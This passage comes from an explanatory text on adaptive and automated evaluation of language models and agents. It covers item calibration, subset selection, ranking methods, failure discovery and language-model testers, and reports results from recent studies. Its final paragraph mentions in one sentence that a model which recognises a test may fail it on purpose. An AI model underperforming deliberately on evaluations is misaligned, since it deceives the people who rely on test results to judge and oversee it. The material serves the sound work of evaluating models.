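A test that the system has a 50% chance of passing is informative because the chance of passing responds most strongly to ability at that point. If ability rises by 0.1, a 50% chance becomes 52.5%, while a 99% chance becomes 99.1%. The result is also noisiest at 50%, but information is the square of this response divided by the variance of the result, and near 50% the stronger response outweighs the noise.

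An item that every subject passes half the time is equivalent to the fair coin. Its discrimination is zero, so it gives no information about a subject's ability.

An adaptive test built on this model starts with an item of middling difficulty. The next item is harder if the subject passes and easier if it fails. After each answer, the tester re-estimates the subject's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. The tester needs to know every item's difficulty and discrimination beforehand, and estimates them by fitting the model to earlier subjects' results, a step called calibration.

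### Following a model through its training

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used adaptive tests to follow language models during training. They calibrated the questions in six published benchmarks on the results of 102 models. They then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models.

One of their measures was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its place in the ranking on another benchmark of the same skill. Another was how much the result jumped about from one saved version to the next, for which a steadily rising curve would score about 1. To find out what the choice of items contributed, they also scored random items in two ways, by the share of correct answers and by estimated ability:

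| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random, share correct | Random, ability | Chosen, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places off in the ranking | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank came from the scoring. With 100 random items, scoring by ability instead of by the share of correct answers reduced the error by 6.3 places. Choosing the items instead of picking them at random reduced it by another 1.9. Choosing the items mattered much more for the steadiness of the curve. With 500 items, ability scoring alone made the curve slightly less steady, while choosing the items cut its jumpiness by more than half.

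Even compared with random items scored in the same way, choosing the items saved a lot of testing when few were used. Ten chosen items predicted ranks slightly better than 100 random ones. This setting favours adaptive testing because a model can do almost nothing at the start of training and a great deal by the end, so most random questions are too hard for it at first and many are too easy later.

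The method also avoided mislabelled questions. In a set of 100 questions from the MMLU benchmark, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive selection included 0.01. A mislabelled question tends to have low discrimination, because a better model is no more likely than a weaker one to choose the wrong answer that is marked as correct.

In a further experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. One model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been too many early on or too few midway through.

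In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of stopping rule a standard part of ATLAS, a testing system built on results from more than 3,000 models. Their curve includes a minimum chance of passing, since even a weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 5,600 items in their data, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by an average of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 to 3.

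Such a test depends on an up-to-date calibration. If no earlier model solved a question, the tester knows only that it is very hard, so all such questions get the same difficulty rating. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches these questions, and the tester then has no basis for choosing among them. Models are now improving so fast that this can happen within months.

### From ability back to a score

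Developers usually want to know what share of the whole benchmark a model would pass. They can't use the pass rate on the chosen items for this, because the tester picks items that the model passes about half the time. A strong model tested on hard items and a weak model tested on easy ones can both score near 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy questions that a model passes 95% of the time, 20 medium ones that it passes half the time and 10 hard ones that it passes 5% of the time. The model's expected score on the whole benchmark is 77%. If an adaptive tester asks only the 20 medium questions, the model will pass about ten, or 50%.

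The correction is to count the results the tester has seen and let the fitted curve predict the rest:

estimated score = (passes seen + sum of predicted chances for the other questions) / number of questions

Here that is (10 + 66.5 + 0.5) / 100, or 77%.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating More with Less* how large the error can be without this correction. They scored each agent by its pass rate on 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing the tasks that other agents had passed closest to half the time. The median error was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random tasks.

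The correction relies on predictions for the questions the tester didn't ask. If an update makes the model in the example fail one easy question in five, its true score drops to 66.5%, but a tester that asks only medium questions will still estimate 77%. As with the gripper that slipped on light parcels, the remedy is to add some random questions as a check.

Another way to correct a score is to draw questions at random, with informative ones more likely to be chosen, and weight each result to offset that preference, as in reweighting to real use. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, note that this requires known selection probabilities and that uneven weights make the estimate noisier. It doesn't work if the tester always picks the single most informative question, because the other questions then have no chance of being chosen.

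### An agent that its developers keep changing

Developers of a working AI product mostly deal with slight changes to the same model, several times a day, rather than a new model every few months. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, examines this situation for an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours.

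She and Lin had records of 574 runs over 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and the other 287 to check how closely a partial test would have matched each run's full score. Splitting the runs by date makes the comparison realistic, because a developer can learn only from earlier versions of the agent.

They compared random questions with two kinds of adaptive test. The simple kind assumes that the agent has one ability and that all questions discriminate equally well. The multidimensional kind gives the agent several abilities and lets each question draw on its own mixture of them. The fixed subset in the table is a set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, which stays the same for every run. The errors are averages in percentage points:

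| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Simple adaptive | Multidimensional adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

If we interpolate between the table's rows, 100 questions from the multidimensional test did as well as about 180 random ones, and 200 did as well as about 330. This saves roughly 40% of the questions, far less than the tenfold reduction for models in training. Different versions of one agent have similar abilities, so matching the questions to the version helps less. Random sampling is also more competitive when the sample is a large part of a small benchmark.

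The simple adaptive test did worse than random questions up to 75 questions and only drew level at 100. A single number for ability can't represent an update that makes the agent better at finding data and worse at analysing them. The tester may ask mostly about one skill and then predict results for the other from it. The multidimensional test guards against this by choosing the question with the highest value of

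p × (1 − p) × variance

where the variance is the tester's remaining uncertainty about the mixture of abilities that the question draws on. Once it has measured one skill well, questions about another become more valuable.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried models with several abilities and got worse results than with a single ability. The two findings may not conflict. She and Lin had almost three times as many runs for calibration, all from closely related agents, and they judged each method by the score on the same benchmark instead of the ranking on a different one. But the more elaborate model may not be better, so a tester should check it on results that weren't used for calibration.

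The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the questions. She and Lin reported the plain pass rate for the random questions, while both adaptive tests used the fitted model to predict the missing answers. They did not try random questions with the multidimensional model's predictions, which would have separated the effect of choosing questions from the effect of predicting answers, as in the training study.

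An error of one point is also smaller than the variation between full runs. If the variance between repeated runs of a question averages 0.09, the score on all 519 questions is typically about a point away from its long-run average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much noise, the 319 questions that a 200-question test leaves out would add little to a decision about whether an update helped.

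### Why the developers chose a fixed subset

Although the multidimensional test was the most accurate, She and Lin put the fixed subset into use. To build it, they sort the questions by estimated difficulty, divide them into as many groups as they want questions, and take the middle question from each group. With 200 questions, the average error is 1.40 points, 0.37 more than with the best adaptive test.

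A fixed subset of questions can be faster to run than an adaptive test. Suppose each question takes five minutes and the system can run 15 at a time. All 519 questions then take just under three hours, and a fixed subset of 200 takes 70 minutes. An adaptive tester that waits for each answer before choosing the next question needs almost 17 hours to ask 200. It could choose 15 at a time, but it would then choose each batch without knowing the results of the other questions in that batch.

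With a fixed subset, every version of the agent also answers the same questions. If the score drops, the developers can see which questions the old version passed and the new one fails. Two adaptive tests might use different questions, so the developers couldn't compare the results directly. Ling and colleagues list both the delay and the differing test paths as general drawbacks of adaptive selection.

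The subset also worked well on runs that She and Lin had not used to build it. They applied it unchanged to 299 runs of five other families of agents, which had different tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions. A subset based on a single day's 14 runs was about as accurate as one based on all four weeks of runs. They did not test whether the adaptive methods transfer to other agents.

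She and Lin also tried skipping questions whose result rarely changes and filling in the usual result. This did worse than random sampling. One version still ran 69% of the questions and had an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for random samples of about the same size. The results of the skipped questions still varied sometimes, and the agent kept changing. If an agent passes each of 100 questions 95% of the time, filling in a pass for all of them overcounts its passes by five on average.

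### When the goal is a ranking

The same shortcut worked well for ranking versions of the agent. With 69% of the questions, its rankings agreed better with the full benchmark than those from random samples of similar size, even though its scores were less accurate. An error that raises every version's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. A developer who only needs to know which version is better can therefore use a method that would be a poor choice for reporting a score.

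Ranking also changes when to stop. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, keep testing only while the order of two neighbouring models is in doubt. The probability that model 1 is better than model 2 is

P = Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where SE is the standard error of each ability estimate and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both standard errors are 0.2, an ability gap of 0.6 gives a probability of 98%, which is enough to stop. A gap of 0.2 gives 76%. To reach 97.5%, the tester would have to ask each of those two models nearly eight times as many questions. If the budget runs out first, it reports a tie.

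When a pair needs more testing, a question to either model helps, so the tester can favour the cheaper one. It picks the model with the highest value of

SE² / ((questions already asked + 1) × cost per question)

Balkır and colleagues tested this with 21 language models on tasks such as summarising and translating, scored between 0 and 1. They held back four models at a time and ranked them using about 2% of the items. Assuming no ties, the rankings had about 87% of pairs in the right order on average, compared with 81% for random sampling at the same cost. Among pairs the method ranked with confidence, 99% were in the right order. Stopping early cut the number of items by a further 32% and the cost by 39%, compared with an adaptive test of fixed length.

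The 2% does not include calibration, which required 17 other models to answer every question. They estimate that the savings offset the calibration after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset. A company that tests several versions a day would reach that number within weeks, but the method isn't worthwhile for someone who wants to compare four models once.

In other work, random tests were good enough for ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, studied programs that pick a task and two agents in each round, see both scores and update a ranking of all the agents. One of the simplest used Elo ratings, which come from chess. It picked tasks and agents at random, counted the higher score as a win, and fitted ratings so that the chance of agent i beating agent j was

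p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve, with an opponent in place of an item. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

Lanctot and colleagues found Elo consistently reliable. They measured the error in identifying and ordering the top three agents on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 10,000 rounds. With eight agents and their scores on 57 Atari video games, Elo's error was 0.033. Sorting the agents by average score was the best method on some of the artificial data, but its error on Atari was 0.242. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for ratings that contradict as few recorded wins as possible, had the lowest error on Atari, 0.019. Both it and Elo picked tasks at random, so its advantage came from how it used the results.

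Choosing the tasks helped when the ranking of agents varied greatly from task to task. On artificial data of this kind, a method that concentrated on a small, representative set of tasks had an error of 0.037, against 0.050 for Elo. On Atari the same method did worse than Elo. Another method, which favoured tasks on which agents scored badly, was among the worst on both kinds of data, because agents could rank quite differently on those tasks than on the rest. Lanctot and colleagues point out that only a few of their methods chose tasks adaptively, so their results show only that random tests are hard to beat.

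### When the goal is to find failures

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to see it fail, and tasks that represent the benchmark fairly are not the best for exposing failures. Asgari and colleagues compared the goals of exposing failures and representing the benchmark on ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each. Their methods pick all the tasks before the agent runs any of them and don't use its earlier results, so this is not active experimentation.

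For estimating the success rate, the method with the best overall rank sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, source and length, and then takes tasks from each category in turn. For finding failures, the best approach was to have a language model rate the difficulty of every task on several points, such as how much reasoning it requires, and start with the hardest. These are the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, with 100 of the 500 tasks:

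| Choice of tasks | Error in success rate | Failures found | Cost of the runs | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 | $1.64 |
| Spread over categories | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 | $1.62 |
| Hardest first | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 | $1.51 |

Starting with the hardest tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found but made the pass rate useless as an estimate of the agent's success rate. Spreading the tasks over categories improved the estimate here but can be less accurate than random selection elsewhere. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Across the ten benchmarks, random selection estimated the success rate significantly better than any of the six methods based on difficulty.

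Asgari and colleagues say that running all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $225, so a 100-task test saves most of that money. Nearly all of the saving comes from running fewer tasks, so choosing the 100 tasks at random would save almost as much.

The last column gives the cost per failure, which is the median cost divided by the median number of failures. Choosing hard tasks found 93% more failures per task but only about 9% more per dollar, because hard tasks take an agent longer and cost more to run. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar set of tasks in several programming languages, each failure cost about $1.95 with random tasks and $2.35 with the hardest ones. A team with a limited number of runs should still start with the hardest tasks, but one with a limited budget may find as many failures by picking at random.

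## Can a language model act as the tester and find capabilities nobody listed?

Starting with the hardest benchmark tasks exposes many failures, but only on existing tasks. A language model could write new ones. It can turn a vague suspicion, such as that an agent loses track of long lists, into a working test within seconds. This helps only if the model is good at choosing tests, and researchers have mostly studied that skill on simpler problems, where the tester is told what to find out.

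### Own queries and borrowed ones

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to work out the rules of three kinds of hidden system:

| Hidden system | What the tester can ask | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program | What it returns for a given list of numbers | Return the third number |
| Formal language | Whether it can produce a given string of letters | Some number of As, then equally many Bs |
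| Equation for preferences | Which of two baskets of goods it prefers | A formula with a weight for each kind of good |

In one condition, GPT-4o received up to 100 random examples and then described the rule. In another, it started with ten random examples and then chose up to 50 queries. The hidden systems always gave the same answer to the same query, so the model didn't have to account for randomness.

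When GPT-4o received only random examples, its scores stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian programs that received the same examples kept improving, so the later examples contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to extract. When GPT-4o could make its own queries, its scores kept rising on all three kinds of system.

The queries might have helped because they produced better data, or because making them improved the model's reasoning. To find out, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from its earlier runs as plain data. On all three kinds of system, it did worse with this record than when it made the queries itself. The Bayesian programs, given the same record, didn't consistently learn more from it than from random examples. GPT-4o's queries therefore mostly helped the run that made them, and weren't especially informative in general.

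An ideal Bayesian learner learns the same amount from a test no matter who chose it, because the posterior depends only on what was tested and what happened. If a learner does better with its own queries than with borrowed ones, that suggests it falls short of this ideal. One plausible reason is that a query usually tests the hypothesis its author has in mind. Suppose a tester suspects that a robot can't lift more than 500 grams, and tries 550 grams. If the robot succeeds, the tester drops the idea. Someone who reads the log later with a different suspicion sees only one more successful lift.

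People show the same pattern. Geng and colleagues borrowed their design from 2010 and 2014 studies by the psychologists Markant and Gureckis, in which some participants chose their own examples and others received the examples somebody else had chosen. The second group got little benefit from the examples.

However, the comparison with GPT-4o changed two things at once. In one run, the model made its own queries and analysed the results in writing after every five. In the other, it was given the data from those queries without the written analysis. Some of the second run's disadvantage may come from the model having less chance to reason. A cleaner experiment would let the model write analyses equally often in both runs.

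Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. A team that gives one model's test records to another therefore shouldn't expect the second to learn as much from them as the first did. Putting the results in a capability table is safer, because it doesn't matter there who chose the tests.

### Do newer models choose better?

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models from 2025 with 517 people. After exploring small grid worlds with unknown rules, people did better than the models at predicting a hidden part of the grid, noticing a changed rule and reaching a goal.

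People and models also explored differently. In all 43 worlds, people sometimes reset the grid to its starting state, and they often then repeated nearly the same moves, as if to change one thing at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the grid in 31 of those worlds. The models also tended to stick with a rule after new observations had contradicted it. The comparison favored people, though, because the human score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, while each model had a single attempt.

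Models from late 2026 are better at planning experiments, but may be unable to carry them out. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simulated laboratory with 35 tasks, such as finding the concentration of an acid. The agent gets a goal but no method, and has to work a robot arm, read the instruments through cameras and decide when it has enough readings. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%.

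To find out what was going wrong, Gao and colleagues took over parts of the work on five of the tasks. These are the success rates:

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |

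The agents could plan these experiments but not handle the equipment. When the handling was done for them, giving them a ready-made method made them do worse, because they followed its steps without watching the apparatus. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

These five are textbook experiments, so the agents may have known the method already. In another group of tasks, the goal is the best possible result, such as the bridge that carries the most weight, and an agent has to build and compare several designs. In 80% of those runs, the agent measured one design at most. This doesn't show that agents are unwilling to experiment, because in 66% of the runs the agent never managed to measure any design of its own, usually because it had failed to put the parts in place. Agents also often gave up early, leaving more than a third of the budget unused in 51% of the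 unsuccessful runs that they ended themselves.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models only to read published results about drugs, genes and cancer cells and give the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rated a random true hypothesis above a random false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so far off that, by the usual scoring rule, the models did no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

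Choosing tests by expected information gain depends on accurate probabilities. Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model to give more accurate probabilities, then used a program to calculate from them which experiment would be most informative. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking the best frontier model to choose. However, the small model had trained on tens of thousands of examples from the same fields. When the researchers left one field out of the training, the model still gave sensible probabilities in that field but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

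### Letting the model propose and a program choose

If language models are good at having ideas but poor at weighing them, the obvious remedy is to divide the work. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, does this as follows:

1. A language model proposes explanations, for example several equations for the speed of a chemical reaction.
2. A program fits each equation to the data and works out how probable it is.
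3. The program picks the experiment on which the probable equations disagree most, which approximates the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. If even the best equation fits badly, the language model proposes new ones.

The last step lets the tester recover when none of its candidates is correct. In one of Murphy's simulated reactions, the candidate equations fit poorly after 6 experiments and again after 15. Both times this led to new proposals, and an equation from the second batch cut the error sharply.

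The chemistry tests had seven adjustable inputs, including temperature and acidity, and a budget of 25 experiments, 22 of them chosen by the agent. With the same number of experiments, the agent predicted new results much more accurately than GPT-5.6-Luna, which read the data and predicted directly. The agent did better even when GPT-5.6-Luna received the experiments the agent had chosen. As with GPT-4o's borrowed queries, good data were not enough without a good way to learn from them. Murphy notes that the comparison didn't equalise computing power.

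The agent also beat a rival system that combined a language model with automatic equation fitting, but not on every reaction. On one, the agent's error after 15 experiments was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for the rival.

It might also be possible to train language models to ask better questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for the expected information gain of its questions in the game Twenty Questions. The model also improved on categories it had not trained on, and on a test in which it questions a patient. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a model learned to imitate the questions of a Bayesian agent, but the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training. It is too early to say whether asking informative questions is a general skill that a model can learn once and apply to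 new tasks.

### Tasks that a model invents

Murphy's agent starts with a specified quantity to predict, but a tester exploring an unfamiliar system has to work out which tasks to try. A person had to put ball size on a list of candidates before Khadke and Veloso's program could discover that it mattered.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, do without a list of tasks. One language model acts as the tester and invents tasks for another, which can be a copy of itself. Each round has four steps:

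1. The tester looks at a random selection of the tasks found so far. At the start there are only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions, a few examples and a way of scoring the answers. It then revises the draft, and adjusts the difficulty if the subject finds the task too easy or too hard.
3. A search finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the tester throws the new one away unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison.
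4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With GPT-4o as both the tester and the model being tested, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about $0.10 each. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, including logic puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. Some results were hard to predict. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

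This procedure looks for novel tests and doesn't calculate how much each one will teach the tester. Seeking novelty suits a search for surprises but not an estimate of how well the subject usually performs, so the share of the 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o passed is not its success rate at anything people ask it to do. In Dubova and colleagues' simulations, scientists who sought novelty ended up with less accurate theories than those who experimented at random.

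### Who checks the grading?

When a task has one correct answer, the task's own program scores the response, and GPT-4o judges the rest. Lu and colleagues had people check both the tasks and the verdicts. They found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid; at that rate, about 100 of the 1,330 would be faulty. Their agreement with the automatic verdicts had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means full agreement on which answers pass, and it was lower for very difficult tasks. When the automatic grading was wrong, it more often passed a bad answer than failed a good one.

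When real successes are rare, even a small grading error rate can produce many false discoveries. Suppose a tester sets 1,000 hard tasks and the subject solves only 50. If the judge grades 95% of both successes and failures correctly, it passes about 48 of the real successes and about 48 of the 950 failures. Half of the surprising capabilities on the resulting list are then grading mistakes.

The risk is visible in an example that Lu and colleagues present as a surprising success at spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to identify an object whose side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, and it answered that the object was a square pyramid. But a pyramid standing on its base looks like a triangle from the side. GPT-4o also gave the pyramid a height of 3 units but the whole object a height of 5. The task seems faulty too, since the front view, taken literally, makes the object 7 units tall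 and the side view makes it 5.

In another example, this time with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the tester, GPT-4o failed a questionable task. It had to invent a cipher that replaced each of the 26 letters with one of ten colour words, but it used animal names, which broke the instructions. However, with ten words for 26 letters, some letters must share a colour, so nobody could reliably decode the message even if GPT-4o had used colours. A person who reads only the summary would learn that GPT-4o is bad at following instructions, but not that these instructions made little sense.

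### What the proposing model leaves out

With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the tester and GPT-4o still the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. Many were stranger than the tasks GPT-4o had generated for itself, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. GPT-4o's list of its own capabilities was therefore far from complete.

Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the tester gave similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that running it again won't fill the gaps. A single run was also incomplete after 5,000 rounds. About 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty check, so another 1,000 rounds would have added roughly 200 tasks. It is unclear how many of these would reveal a new capability, because the same model that proposes the tasks also checks whether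 they are new.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several different models as testers. This helps more if the models miss different capabilities. If each of three testers has a 50% chance of missing a capability, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they were trained on the same texts and tend to miss the same capabilities, that chance stays close to 50%.

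Some gaps come from the set-up. Every task was a single exchange of text, so the tester could not have discovered what GPT-4o can do with a web browser or in a task that takes a hundred steps.

### Choosing from a map of capabilities

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) separate inventing tests from choosing them. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and write about 109 problems for each capability. Testing one system on every capability takes 8,529 problems. To use fewer problems, the tester measures a few capabilities and predicts performance on the others.

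It does this with a map. Another program turns the description of each capability into a point, so that similar descriptions are close together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then assumes that nearby capabilities have similar scores. Before any test, it is equally unsure about every score. If the tester measures one capability precisely, its uncertainty about another falls to

remaining variance = original variance × (1 − ρ²)

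where ρ is the assumed correlation between the two scores, which shrinks with distance on the map. With a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains. With 0.3, 91% remains.

The tester can choose the next capability by taking the one with the largest remaining variance, or the one that would most reduce the average variance over all the capabilities not yet tested. Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules on the results of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The tester could pick from half of the capabilities and had to predict the results on the other half. Both rules reduced the prediction error at about the same pace, but the one based on the average reduced the uncertainty of the predictions faster. The experiment didn't compare either rule with random picking, so it doesn't show how much testing either would save.

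Another limitation is that the formula contains no test scores, so the tester's uncertainty depends on where it has tested and not on whether the subject passed. It would test the capabilities in the same order for a strong subject and a weak one, unless it also used the scores to re-estimate how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Without that step, the method is closer to a plan fixed in advance than to active experimentation. To find what the subject is best at, the tester can use a different rule, which Afkanpour and colleagues also mention. This rule favours capabilities whose predicted score is both high and uncertain, so the results affect what the tester tries next.

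The map can also be misleading because it reflects how people describe capabilities. A subject may be good at one skill and bad at another that sounds nearly the same. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini could fetch the key from only some parts of its grid world.

The grading was more reliable here, because most mathematics problems have one right answer. o4-mini wrote each solution and then checked it in a separate step. The researchers worked through 180 problems by hand and found wrong solutions to eight. The automatic check had caught seven of them, but it had also rejected 14 correct solutions. The researchers also noticed that many problems for the same capability were nearly alike, so 109 problems may cover less than 109 more varied ones would.

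The model o4-mini wrote the list before testing began, and the tester never added to it. Afkanpour and colleagues would like the tester to pick an empty spot on the map and have a model describe a capability that belongs there. This would combine the two approaches, but they haven't built it yet.

### Raising one demand at a time

The result of a single task gives little evidence of why a computer-use agent passed or failed. Reformatting a spreadsheet, for instance, requires the agent to find the right menu, enter exact values and keep track of many cells. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) rate such demands on seven scales from 0 to 5. The ratings depend on the task, not on how agents perform. On the scale for repeated work, for example, a task with two or three items to change by hand is level 2, four to six items is level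 3, and seven to twelve is level 4.

The tester then writes a task with one main demand at a chosen level and keeps the other demands within limits. It raises the level after a clear pass and lowers it after a clear failure. If an agent can change three slides but not nine, the next task might involve five. The same method could find the heaviest parcel a robot can lift, but here a language model has to write each task.

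The tester doesn't count every unsuccessful run as a failure by the agent. It discards the run if the program under test crashes or the starting files are wrong. If the agent is still working at the 50-step limit, the result is inconclusive. In unclear cases, the tester simplifies or repeats the task before drawing a conclusion about the agent.

The agents had different limits. Gemini 3.5 Flash was good at entering precise values and finding the right target, but had trouble treating many items consistently. Kimi-K2.6 was reliable at clicking and typing, while Seed-2.1-Pro had more difficulty with dragging and scrolling. An overall score would have hidden these differences. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen tasks, so we can't tell from them how many runs the step-by-step search saved.

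A language model also writes the programs that grade these tasks. Wang and colleagues had people judge 400 of Kimi's runs, and the programs' verdicts matched the human ones on 84% of them. That is good enough for an average over many runs but risky for locating a limit. If the tester places a limit between one pass and one failure, both verdicts have to be right, which happens only 71% of the time if errors are independent. A tester should repeat the runs on either side of a limit before reporting it.

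Wang and colleagues also use their system to widen a benchmark's coverage. In four rounds, the number of different software operations their tasks had covered rose from 127 to 487. The system looks for untested operations in a catalogue of what each program can do, so it relies less on a model's suggestions, but only for features the catalogue lists.

### Inability or a poor prompt?

A pass shows that the subject can do the task at least sometimes, unless the grader was wrong or the subject was lucky. A failure is weaker evidence, because the subject might succeed if asked differently. Finding a prompt that brings out an ability is called elicitation. A tester that invents thousands of tasks usually does little of this, trying only one prompt for each, though Lu and colleagues at least told the subject to reason step by step, which often helps.

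The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how well a model does as a tester. Geng and colleagues tried four prompts with GPT-4o on the same hidden programs. It scored 50.8 when asked to analyse the results freely between queries, but 19.2 when asked to write its current guess as a Python program. The Python prompt was the best of the four for hidden equations, however, so a tester can't rely on one prompt for every task.

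A failure to find an ability is stronger evidence that the subject lacks it when the tester has tried more prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten reliably brings out a certain ability. A tester that tries ten random prompts misses it 35% of the time, and needs 29 to bring that below 5%. But more prompts mean more chances to pass by luck. If the subject can't do the task but passes 5% of the time by guessing, 29 attempts will include at least one pass 77% of the time. The tester should therefore repeat any successful prompt on new examples.

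Another approach is to do part of the task for the subject, as Gao and colleagues did in the simulated laboratory. When GPT-6 Astra had to run the whole experiment, it succeeded in measuring a spring's stiffness or a lens's focal length 20% of the time (the first row of their results). When somebody else handled the equipment, it succeeded 90% of the time. The second result shows that the model can usually work out how to make these measurements, which the first result alone might have led one to doubt. Someone who wants a robot to run the whole experiment should still expect the 20% rate, but someone who has a technician can expect 90%.

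Processing a model's answers differently can also help. Igoe and colleagues found that a simple mathematical correction made stated probabilities much more accurate without changing how a model ranked the hypotheses, so the useful information was already in the answers. However, they needed cases with known outcomes to fit the correction.

None of these methods can prove that an ability is absent, because an untried prompt might work better and a model that recognises a test may fail it on purpose. A tester that has tried 29 prompts without success can report that result and list the prompts, so that the next tester can try different ones.
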